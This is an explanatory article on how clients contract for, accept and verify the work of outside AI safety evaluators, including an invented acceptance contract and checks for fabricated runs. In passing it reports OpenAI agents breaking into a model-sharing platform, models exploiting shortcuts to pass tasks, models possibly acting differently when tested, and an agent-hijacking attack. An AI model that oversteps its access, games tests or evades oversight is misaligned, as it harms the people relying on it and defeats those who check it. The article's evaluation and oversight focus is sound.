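# Checking and owning the work of contracted AI evaluators

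## Who hires outside AI evaluators, and what do they receive?

In contracted AI evaluation, a company or public body (the client) pays an outside organisation (the evaluator) to test an AI system or to review its developer's claims about its safety. Evaluators typically ask whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its developer's safeguards withstand attack. The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

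When the work arrives, the client has to decide whether the evaluator really did it, whether it is good enough to accept and pay for, and who owns the resulting tests, records and reports. These questions come up in any contract for services, but they are harder to answer for AI evaluations, partly because the client is buying information about something it cannot easily observe and is often the company being evaluated.

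### Three arrangements

In most publicly documented work, a developer hires an evaluator to test the developer's own model, usually shortly before release. OpenAI has worked this way since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It offers every evaluator compensation, either in money or in credits towards the cost of running its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result.

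For its June evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit, received the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a setup guide for the software around OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR says it takes no fees from AI companies, but it gets access to unreleased models and does not pay for all the computing power it uses, so even an unpaid evaluator has benefits it could lose.

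A government may also buy tests of systems that it did not build. It then depends on the evaluator for the work and on the developer for access to the model. It can instead test with its own staff, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The team first thought them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time. A government that contracts out its testing has to learn from the evaluator what was tried and what failed, which its own staff would have known at first hand.

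The newest arrangement puts the evaluator inside the developer's company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and speak directly to staff. The case for this arrangement is that testing only the finished model misses some risks. Apollo Research, a London evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst harms could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke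 into a platform for sharing AI models, and says no test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo sells evaluation and wants this kind of access, but its point about timing holds regardless of that interest.

### What the work consists of and what it leaves behind

OpenAI sorts its outside work into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing, and the three leave very different things behind.

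In an independent evaluation, the evaluator uses its own methods and chooses or builds a set of tasks. Software called a harness presents each task to the model, gives it tools such as a command line, and records what it does. Each attempt at a task is called a run, and its record is called a transcript, which includes the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. A program, a person or another AI model marks each run, and the evaluator adds up the marks to get a score. OpenAI arranged independent evaluations of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Some evaluators tested versions with fewer safeguards to see what the model could do without them.

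In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests and outside reviewers judge whether they were sound. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The concern was that a malicious user might retrain the model until it became dangerous, and few organisations outside the large laboratories can retrain a model at the scale needed to test this. Reviewers therefore spent several weeks examining OpenAI's test records and its account of the retraining. They gave OpenAI structured recommendations and produced no new score. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that such a review cannot catch errors that arise only when someone runs the tests. It treats replication, in which an outsider repeats the developer's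 own tests, as a separate kind of work, and also describes a "holistic review" of the whole argument from test results to a safety conclusion.

Expert probing depends on individual judgement. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biology specialists a version of the model that refuses nothing and asked them to work through scenarios they devised themselves. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. The result is a set of survey answers with no answer key to check them against, and a second panel might score the same conversations differently.

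Anything that the contract requires the evaluator to hand over is a deliverable. Each of the usual ones lets the client check something different.

| Deliverable | What it is | What the client can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Methods, findings and limits in prose | What the evaluator concluded, and on what stated grounds |
| Scores | Marks for each run or task, and totals | Whether the figures in the report add up |
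| Transcripts | The record of every run | What the model did, and how many runs left a record |
| Test questions | Tasks, with answers or marking rules | Whether the test measures what the client asked about |
| Harness | The software that conducts the runs | Whether a bug or a setting held the model back |
| Test environment | The machines, files and network in which the model acts | Whether the tasks were solvable, and whether the model could reach the internet |

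A client may get only the first two. The public usually gets less. The "system cards" that developers issue with new models mention outside results, but NPR found that they can give little detail on how evaluators reached them. One project can also produce more than one report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved what could be disclosed, and a public version followed.

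### Why the report alone is not enough

Suppose a contract calls for one run on each of 500 tasks, and the evaluator reports a success rate of 62%. If the evaluator secretly ran only 300 of the tasks, picked at random, the expected score would be the same. The sampling error would grow from about 2.2 percentage points to 2.8 (the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ n, with n falling from 500 to 300), but an evaluator hiding the missing runs would report the smaller figure. An evaluator could also make up all 500 results and report 62%.

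Honest work has a milder version of the same problem. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain runs. Another competent team could have applied a different rule to those runs, using the same transcripts, and reached a very different number. A client who saw only the number would not know that the evaluators had chosen a rule.

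The effort behind a finding is just as hard to see. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, cut its plans to fit, and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The article says they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have much worse judgement than human researchers. Readers know about the four days and the AI agents because the evaluators disclosed them. A less scrupulous evaluator could have left both out, and its report would have looked more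 thorough.

The size of the gap depends on the client. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can in principle see the evaluator's traffic, although OpenAI sometimes agrees to keep no record of it. A government that has bought tests of someone else's model cannot see that traffic unless the contract provides access.

The work behind a finished report can go wrong in three ways. The evaluator may have left work undone, by skipping runs or not reading the transcripts it promised to read. It may have done the work badly, for example by using a broken tool that stopped the model from finishing tasks it could otherwise do, or a marking program that counted correct answers as wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication reveals such errors, as well as results that change greatly with small changes in wording or with the setting that controls how random the model's output is.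 Finally, the evaluator may have reported the work inaccurately, by naming the wrong model version, dropping inconvenient runs, or treating a failure to find a danger as proof that none exists.

The distinction matters because different evidence exposes each failure. Proof that 500 runs took place does not show that the harness worked, and even with a flawless harness, the summary may not match the transcripts. The failures can also occur together or separately. An evaluator that runs 300 tasks and reports 500 has both left work undone and misreported it. SecureBio did less testing than it had planned and published that fact, so a client could complain about the amount of testing but would have little reason to complain about the reporting. The acceptance terms, the contract's rules for deciding whether a deliverable is good enough, determine which shortfalls entitle a client to refuse the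 work.

### When the client is the one being judged

A developer that commissions a test of its own model may not lose out when the evaluator cuts corners, as a buyer normally would. If a faulty harness makes the model look less dangerous than it is, the fault helps a company that wants to release it. The people who bear the risk, such as customers and the public, have no contract with the evaluator and no right to inspect anything. A developer with the right to reject deficient work can also use it to reject unwelcome findings, and one that owns the transcripts can keep everyone else from reading them.

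Developers also have most of the leverage before work starts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI published the four areas and seven principles it wants outside assessors to work to, including time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's rule that no payment depends on results removes the crudest incentive to please the company, but evaluators still have the wish to be invited back. METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and its subsidised computing encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies it assesses.

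More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September asking for more independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: no ownership or governance by a leading AI company, no other significant business with one, and no reward that depends on the findings. People who meet that standard and know the work may be scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies already.

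### Who has been appointed

Embedded evaluation went from proposal to signed agreements within about two months. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 18 September, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work and will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it told AFP that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Both sides remain free to work with others, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.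 Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' letter.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It says each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027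 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord still doesn't settle who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

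- Apollo Research has six people in the company for four months, to find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. It takes no payment.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

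Goodfire's role looks more like technical support than inspection. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

The access is also narrower than Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce may publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to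 deepen the relationships over time.

By early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed in public about what work they had agreed on. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment to cover "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at the safety group Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

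## What should a contract require before evaluation work is accepted?

OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about what Apollo was supposed to examine. A contract normally settles that in its statement of work, which describes what the evaluator will do and deliver. Acceptance criteria are pass-or-fail tests for each deliverable, based on that description. After delivery, the client has a fixed period to apply the tests, then accepts the work or rejects it with reasons. If the client rejects the work, the evaluator usually gets time to correct the fault, and the client inspects it again. Acceptance normally triggers payment.

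If the statement of work promises only "a thorough assessment of cyber risk", the later steps have no criteria for judging the report. The client and the evaluator could disagree about whether almost any report was thorough enough, and the contract would not settle the dispute.

The client also has to plan its inspection before the work starts. The US Department of Energy's *Part 46* (2025) reproduces the federal rules on quality assurance, under which agencies should write a surveillance plan alongside the statement of work. The plan lists which work needs surveillance and how it will be done. For an AI evaluation, it might call for weekly delivery of transcripts, or for an agency employee to sit in on some runs. If the client leaves this planning until the end, it may find that the harness never recorded the logs needed for inspection.

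### What US federal contracts provide

*Inspection of Services-Fixed-Price* (1996) is the standard inspection clause for fixed-price services in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (clause 52.246-4), the common rulebook for US federal purchasing. The contractor must maintain an inspection system acceptable to the government and keep complete records of its inspections. The government may inspect the services wherever and whenever practicable during the contract, as long as it does not unduly delay the work.

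If the work falls short, the government can make the contractor redo it at no extra charge (re-performance). If redoing the work can't fix the defect, the government can require changes to future work and cut the price to reflect the reduced value of what it received. If the contractor doesn't act promptly, the government can have someone else do the work at the contractor's expense or terminate the contract for default.

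Price reduction may matter more in AI evaluation than in most services, because some of the work cannot be repeated. The developer may have replaced the pre-release version of the model, or the training run that an embedded evaluator was meant to observe may be over.

The government has been rewriting the whole regulation since 2025, but the revised text keeps this clause's number and 1996 wording. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* has required defence contracting officers to use the revised quality-assurance rules since 1 February 2026. The revised rules are still interim. By 18 September the government had proposed eight of the twelve formal rules that will replace them, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul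 heads to formal rulemaking process* and the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) cover the two batches of proposed rules, and neither lists Part 46.

Contracts with other payment terms use other clauses, and these differ on what happens when the client stays silent.

| Type of contract and clause | If the client stays silent | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price services (52.246-4) | No rule that silence means acceptance | Repeat the work free, or cut the price |
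| Cost-reimbursement services (52.246-5) | No rule that silence means acceptance | Repeat the work for no additional fee, or cut the fee |
| Services paid by the hour (52.246-6) | Presumed accepted 60 days after delivery | Correction on demand for six months after acceptance, at an hourly rate without profit |
| Fixed-price research whose main product is something other than reports (52.246-7) | The contractor remains responsible for defects | Correct or replace the work, or cut the price |

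Under procurement rules, an agency that buys evaluation as a commercial service must by default rely on the contractor to check its own work before delivery. This default suits AI evaluation badly, because an evaluation report fits the rules' definition of a complex item well. The qualities of a complex item are "not wholly visible in the end item", so the buyer has to establish them step by step as the work proceeds. The rules call for stricter quality standards for such items.

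The rules also grade defects by their consequences. A nonconformance is major if it is likely to make the work fail or materially reduce its usefulness, and minor otherwise. In an AI evaluation, a mislabelled chart would be minor, and 300 runs on the wrong model version would be major. Officials ordinarily give the contractor a chance to correct the work if the schedule allows. If the work is not corrected and the defect is major, they ordinarily reject it, though they can accept it at a lower price if they need it urgently.

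### Silence, and defects that appear later

The 60-day presumption is a form of deemed acceptance, which treats a client that says nothing by a deadline as having approved the work. Without it, a client could use a report for months without paying. The rule especially helps an evaluator whose client dislikes the result and would rather not respond to the report.

The client risks letting the deadline pass before anyone has checked the work properly. Reading 4,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person almost 17 weeks of full-time work. Leaving the deadline out of the contract doesn't remove the risk. Federal officials, for example, must give prompt notice of a rejection because the law may otherwise treat their silence as acceptance. One compromise is to start the review period only when the last piece of evidence arrives, and to make payment due if the client stays silent,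 while preserving the client's claims over runs that turn out not to exist.

Acceptance usually ends the client's right to complain about faults it could have found. Under the fixed-price research clause, acceptance is final except for fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects, which are faults that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. A client that received only a report could plausibly call a broken marking program a latent defect. That argument would be harder to make if the client had received every transcript and opened none, since a reasonable inspection might have exposed the problem. Clients should still ask for the transcripts, but they should budget for people to examine them.

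### How European Union contracts differ

The contract template of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, includes both the tender specifications and the contractor's tender as annexes. If a bidder promised to read every failed transcript, that promise would therefore be part of its contract. A European Maritime Safety Agency contract requires the agency to approve the work and pay within a time limit unless it rejects all or part of the deliverables. Partial rejection is useful in evaluation because the scores may be sound even if the summary is misleading.

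Under general conditions from the European Commission (2013), the client may reduce or recover payments in proportion to the obligations the contractor left unperformed. The client may also claim compensation or liquidated damages (a sum the parties fix in advance for a breach). An EU supply contract in the clause library Law Insider extends the price reduction to low-quality work, including a document the client still cannot approve after the contractor corrects it. "Low quality" gives the client more discretion than "unperformed", so a contract that uses the phrase needs criteria for quality as well as quantity.

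### What published AI tenders ask for

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, has sought contractors to help it assess general-purpose models, in a tender worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six lots. Five deal with particular risks, such as offensive hacking and loss of control over AI, and the sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents.

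For the five risk lots, contractors must hold workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds, and build new evaluation tools "private to the Commission". They must also write a standard procedure and reporting template, give regular briefings, and carry out more complex tests on request.

The notice contains no acceptance terms, and its descriptions are too loose to serve as criteria. It calls for "multiple" workshops and "regular" briefings, but a contract would need a number and a timetable. The evaluation tools are harder to judge, because a tool can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Before accepting one, the client would want evidence that it gives sensible scores for models whose abilities are well known.

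Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) published a notice for a review of its AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods. Such a review produces a judgement about methods, so counting runs would make no sense. The client could instead specify which documents the reviewers must read, which staff they must interview and which questions they must answer.

### Which criteria suit an AI evaluation

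A client can draw many acceptance criteria from two guides to valid testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, Britain and the EU. Its *Best Practice* addresses outside evaluators and covers automatically marked tests. It leaves AI agents mostly to other guides, though many of its practices also apply to agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers agents from the point of view of a developer that hires evaluators.

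A contract should specify the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each, because they affect the score's error differently. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on average, and its success rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. With T tasks and k attempts at each, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.1225/T + 0.1275/(kT). The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from chance variation between attempts at the same task. For 400 tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is 2.5 points. Five attempts at each task reduce it to 1.9, but more attempts could never bring it below 1.75. Using the same 2,000 runs on 2,000 different tasks would reduce it to 1.1. If the contract required only "2,000 runs", the evaluator could save money by writing fewer tasks and repeating them.

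The contract must also specify how the attempts combine into a score. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistook one for the other would badly misjudge the model.

The model's name is not enough to identify what the evaluator tested. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. The serving company matters because the same model may have materially different capabilities when different companies run it.

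Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving its instructions, tools or settings. Evaluators should do this on different tasks from the ones they report, or they may fit the set-up to the test. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. A contract for "400 tasks" should therefore specify whether the 400 include the tuning tasks. If the evaluator tuned on 300 and reported on the other 100, the standard error in the example would double, from 1.9 to 3.8 points.

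Elicitation effort is harder to specify than a number of tasks. A client can require the evaluator to record each set-up it tried, the result, and why it kept or dropped that set-up. The client can also fix a budget for each run, usually in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The budget can greatly affect results. OpenAI cites hacking tests by Britain's AISI in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit.

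The evaluator should also keep full transcripts of the model's work, and of the marking if another AI model did it. It should label each transcript as part of a trial, a tuning run or the final test. Without labels, the evaluator could present its best trial runs as final ones, perhaps by accident.

### An example contract for 4,000 runs

In an invented contract, a developer pays $400,000 for a test of how well its model finds and repairs security flaws in software. The model attempts each of 400 scored tasks five times in each of two configurations, for a total of 4,000 runs. The first configuration uses the evaluator's harness, and the second uses the developer's coding agent. OpenAI asks outside evaluators for something similar, so that they test its models with at least the software that customers are likely to use.

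| Deliverable | Price | Passes if | Fails if, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | $20,000 | It states the claim under test, the token budget, the marking rule and the treatment of cheating, and both sides sign it before the first scored run | It leaves the treatment of cheating for later |
| Tasks and marking programs | $40,000 | There are 400 scored tasks, none used for tuning, and a known correct repair of each gets full marks | A correct repair fails because of an unstated rule about file names |
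| Elicitation log | $40,000 | It covers every set-up tried on 60 separate tuning tasks, including those the client suggested in writing | It gives only the final settings |
| Run records and transcripts | $200,000 | There are 4,000 records, each with its own transcript, and at most 20 technical failures in either configuration | Two records point to the same transcript |
| Scores | $40,000 | The individual marks add up to the totals, and human markers agree with the program on at least 190 of 200 random runs | The totals leave out runs without explanation |
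| Report | $60,000 | It gives the uncertainty, the budget, any excluded runs and the checks for cheating, refusals and broken tasks | It contains a figure that no set of runs produces |

The contract allows some technical failures because a few crashes are likely in 4,000 runs, and a zero-failure rule would give the client an excuse to reject any evaluation. Twenty failures in a configuration's 2,000 runs could change its score by at most one percentage point, even if all twenty would otherwise have succeeded. The criterion for run records assumes that the records are genuine, which the client has to check by other means.

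Suppose the evaluator delivers only 3,700 records, and the missing 300 are all five attempts at the 60 hardest tasks in the second configuration. The client rejects the deliverable and identifies the gap, and the evaluator does the missing runs at its own expense. If the model version no longer exists, the client has to settle for a lower price. Under the EU's proportional rule, it could deduct 7.5% of the $200,000 for this deliverable, or $15,000. Under the US rule, which is based on reduced value, it could argue for a larger deduction, because the second configuration's score now covers only the easier tasks and the two configurations can be compared on only 340 tasks. The parties can prevent that argument by pricing each part of the work in advance, which the Department of Energy text suggests for services.

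A client that needs the results at once can accept them conditionally and set a deadline for the rest. It should hold back at least the cost of finishing the work, plus the related profit. If the work is incomplete because of the client, the evaluator should still be paid. SecureBio, for example, lost one of its five agreed days with OpenAI's model, and an evaluator in that position should not bear the cost of tests it had no time to run.

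If an evaluator fabricates records, the contract should let the client terminate and recover the full price. If the worst penalty for inventing 300 runs were a $15,000 deduction, a dishonest evaluator would risk only the money it had not earned.

### Accepting the work without endorsing the findings

None of the six criteria depends on how well the model does. The contract can add that acceptance means the evaluator did the agreed work, not that the client agrees with the findings. This is close to the federal rule, under which acceptance acknowledges that services meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements. After accepting a report, a government can still order a second opinion, and a developer can publish its objections but still has to pay for the work.

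Without this separation, a promise that payment won't depend on results means little. A client can tie payment to the findings without saying so, by rejecting a report as "unsatisfactory" or demanding endless unpaid corrections. Bonuses create the opposite problem, because an evaluator that earns extra for each vulnerability has a reason to exaggerate minor ones. A fixed fee for each completed deliverable avoids both problems. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the EU's AI Office calls for broader independence, with evaluators free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

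It can be hard to judge the work separately from its findings when the result depends on how the evaluator treats certain runs, as it did in METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. A client could present an objection to the six-hour figure as an objection to the method, and that objection might be valid. The safest criterion for accepting the work is that the evaluator followed the rule in the signed plan and reported the result both with and without the disputed runs. The client can then argue for the figure it prefers without withholding payment.

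As with any checklist, an evaluator could meet all six criteria and still do mediocre work, for instance by writing 400 repetitive tasks. An independent specialist could review the tasks and the plan before the scored runs begin, when nobody yet knows whether the result will please the client.

### When the client blames "poor elicitation"

Suppose the evaluator in the invented contract reports a success rate of 38%. The developer got 55% in its own tests and hoped to use that figure in its marketing. It rejects the report, saying that the evaluator elicited the model's abilities poorly.

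The developer can reasonably argue that it should not have to pay in full, even if the records are complete, because it ordered a measurement of what the model can do and received a measurement of something else. OpenAI argues that, when a test is supposed to measure capability, "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". If the evaluator stopped many runs just as the model was making progress, the 38% reflects the token limit as well as the model's ability. The developer also probably knows better than anyone how to get good work from its model.

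The evaluator can reply that there is always another instruction, tool or larger budget to try. A client could therefore make this complaint about any score, and will tend to make it only about scores it dislikes. OpenAI accepts that a result can stand as a lower bound if evaluators have pushed as far as is feasible, performance is still improving, and the report says so clearly. The developer also signed the plan, including the token limit, and one of the two configurations used the developer's own coding agent. The developer's 55% might come from tuning on similar tasks, or from counting runs in which the model cheated.

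If the evaluator kept to the agreed budget and tried the developer's suggestions, it has the stronger case because it delivered the measurement the developer ordered. The developer can pay for more runs if it wants a larger budget. But if the log shows that the evaluator ignored the suggestions or used a lower limit than the plan allowed, the developer has the stronger case and can reject the work for breach of contract. The breach would be equally serious if the score had been 70%.

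The dispute is harder to settle if the contract asked for "the strongest credible elicitation" and set no budget. Deciding what was credible takes expert judgement, and the developer should not judge its own complaint, so the contract could name a neutral expert. The expert would pick 40 of the tasks at random and have the evaluator repeat each one five times with the developer's preferred set-up. Comparing the same tasks under both set-ups removes most of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. On the earlier assumptions, and if the new set-up helps about equally on every task, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, so the comparison would very likely detect a real gap of 17 points.

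If no such gap appears, the developer pays for both the original work and the repeat. If one does, the evaluator should redo the test at its own expense only if it knew, or should have known, of the better set-up when it did the work. Either way, the report should keep the original score alongside the new one, because otherwise the developer could keep ordering repeats until it got a score it liked.

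The parties could also prevent many of these disputes by having the client accept or reject the elicitation log before it sees the scores. This resembles preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice. This approach works less well when the client can see the evaluator's traffic and work out the scores.

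In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer is more likely to complain that the evaluator tried too hard. OpenAI warns that testers can overstate a risk by giving an attack too large a budget. The parties should use the signed plan to settle that complaint too. If the developer agreed to a budget of 100 million tokens per run, it can still argue in public that few real attackers would use that many, but it can't refuse to pay for that reason.

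## How can a client tell whether the tests were actually run?

Before paying for the 4,000 run records and transcripts in the example contract, the client has to check that they are genuine. It can use five kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: the evaluator's report, the complete transcripts, structured log files, the developer's own record of calls to its model, and attestation, which is evidence from cryptography or secure hardware that a stated program ran on stated inputs.

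To see what each would catch, suppose that the evaluator reports 4,000 runs but performed only 3,540. It delivers 3,720 transcripts, 180 of which are copies of others. (These figures, like the contract, are invented.)

### What a report can give away

A report proves only that the evaluator was willing to sign it. That has some value, because a false statement in a signed report may be fraud, but the client often has nothing to compare the report's claims with. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that many of OpenAI's own published results leave out the number of trials or how the test was run.

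In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some written by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each report 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on the access, computing power, time and money the evaluators had. A reader would need those details to judge whether the claimed amount of work was possible.

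Arithmetic can sometimes expose a false run count. Over 4,000 runs, the success rate must be a multiple of 0.025%, so a reported rate of 56.51% would be impossible. But a false count can easily pass this check by luck. An evaluator that claimed 4,000 runs but had 2,000 successes in 3,540 would report 56.50%, which is also the rate for 2,260 successes in 4,000.

### Counting the transcripts and finding the copies

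A client that counts the files will find 3,720 transcripts, with 280 missing. It must also compare the transcripts' contents to find the copies.

The quickest way to find copied files is to compute a hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents by a standard formula, and identical files always have identical hashes. But changing even one character changes the hash, so an evaluator could defeat the check by giving each copy a new run number. The client should first remove run numbers and dates, then compare only what the model wrote, the commands it gave and the results it received.

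Two long, identical transcripts almost certainly come from one run, unless the harness saved the model's replies and reused them. Two separate runs can match if the answer is a single letter, but they are very unlikely to match over an hour of work on a software flaw. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that some variation remains even at the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, for example because of how the provider groups requests together.

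Removing the 180 copies leaves 3,540 distinct runs. That is 460 runs, or 11.5%, short, far more than the 20 technical failures the contract allows in each configuration. Under the proportional rule in EU contracts, the client could deduct $23,000 of the $200,000 for this deliverable. If the client had only counted files, it would have deducted $14,000.

Complete transcripts let the client recount successes and look for broken tasks, but they don't prove that the model under test produced the text. The evaluator could have used a cheaper model and put the wrong name on the results. It could also have skipped some runs and filled the gaps by asking a language model to reword copies of real transcripts or invent new ones, and a reader who checked a few of them might not notice.

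### What structured logs add

Free-form transcripts are hard to compare with a contract, so many evaluators use software that writes records in a fixed format. One widely used example is Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, an Inspect log contains the planned number of runs and the number that finished without error. It also identifies the model and the version of the test code, and flags any changes to that code not saved to its version history. Each run has a task number, an attempt number, a unique identifier, start and finish times, a token count, and a note of any error or limit that stopped it.

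With these fields, the client can lay out the contract as a grid of 400 tasks, five attempts and two configurations, and check that each of the 4,000 cells contains exactly one run. In the example, 280 cells are empty and 180 contain copies. The grid also shows whether the gaps are scattered or concentrated in particular tasks, which matters a great deal for the score.

The times provide another check. If an average run takes 40 minutes, the 2,000 runs in one configuration add up to about 1,333 hours. Under the default settings given in UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect works on 11 runs at once, so each configuration should take about five days. If the log showed all 2,000 runs within 24 hours, about 56 would have had to run at once, and the client could compare that with the limit recorded in the log. The client could also check that no run produced tokens faster than the developer's servers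 can generate them.

Timestamps can also reveal copying. In the example, the evaluator gave the 180 copies new start times, but the pauses between steps match the originals to the second. Response times on real servers vary too much for separate runs to match that closely.

Some mismatches have innocent explanations, and the client should rule these out before accusing anyone:

- If an evaluation crashes and the evaluator restarts it, Inspect can reuse the finished runs and write a new file without deleting the old one. An evaluator that delivers both files will deliver some runs twice. Those copies should have the same start times as the originals, unlike the 180 in the example.
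- If someone stops an evaluation early, the log still contains the originally planned number of runs. Newer versions of Inspect add a separate count of the runs that the log really contains, and the client should use that one.
- A damaged file can look like an empty one. Release notes from UK AISI list a fix, made after 25 October 2026, so that Inspect raises an error when a cut-off log reads as empty.

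A structured log is a file on the evaluator's computer, so the evaluator can change it. Inspect lets people correct a score after the run and keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. This history is useful if the evaluator is honest, but a dishonest one could enter any name, or edit the file with other software and leave no history. Fabricating a consistent log takes more care than inventing a total, because the times, token counts and attempt numbers must agree, but a short program could generate most of it.

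### Comparing the logs with the developer's records

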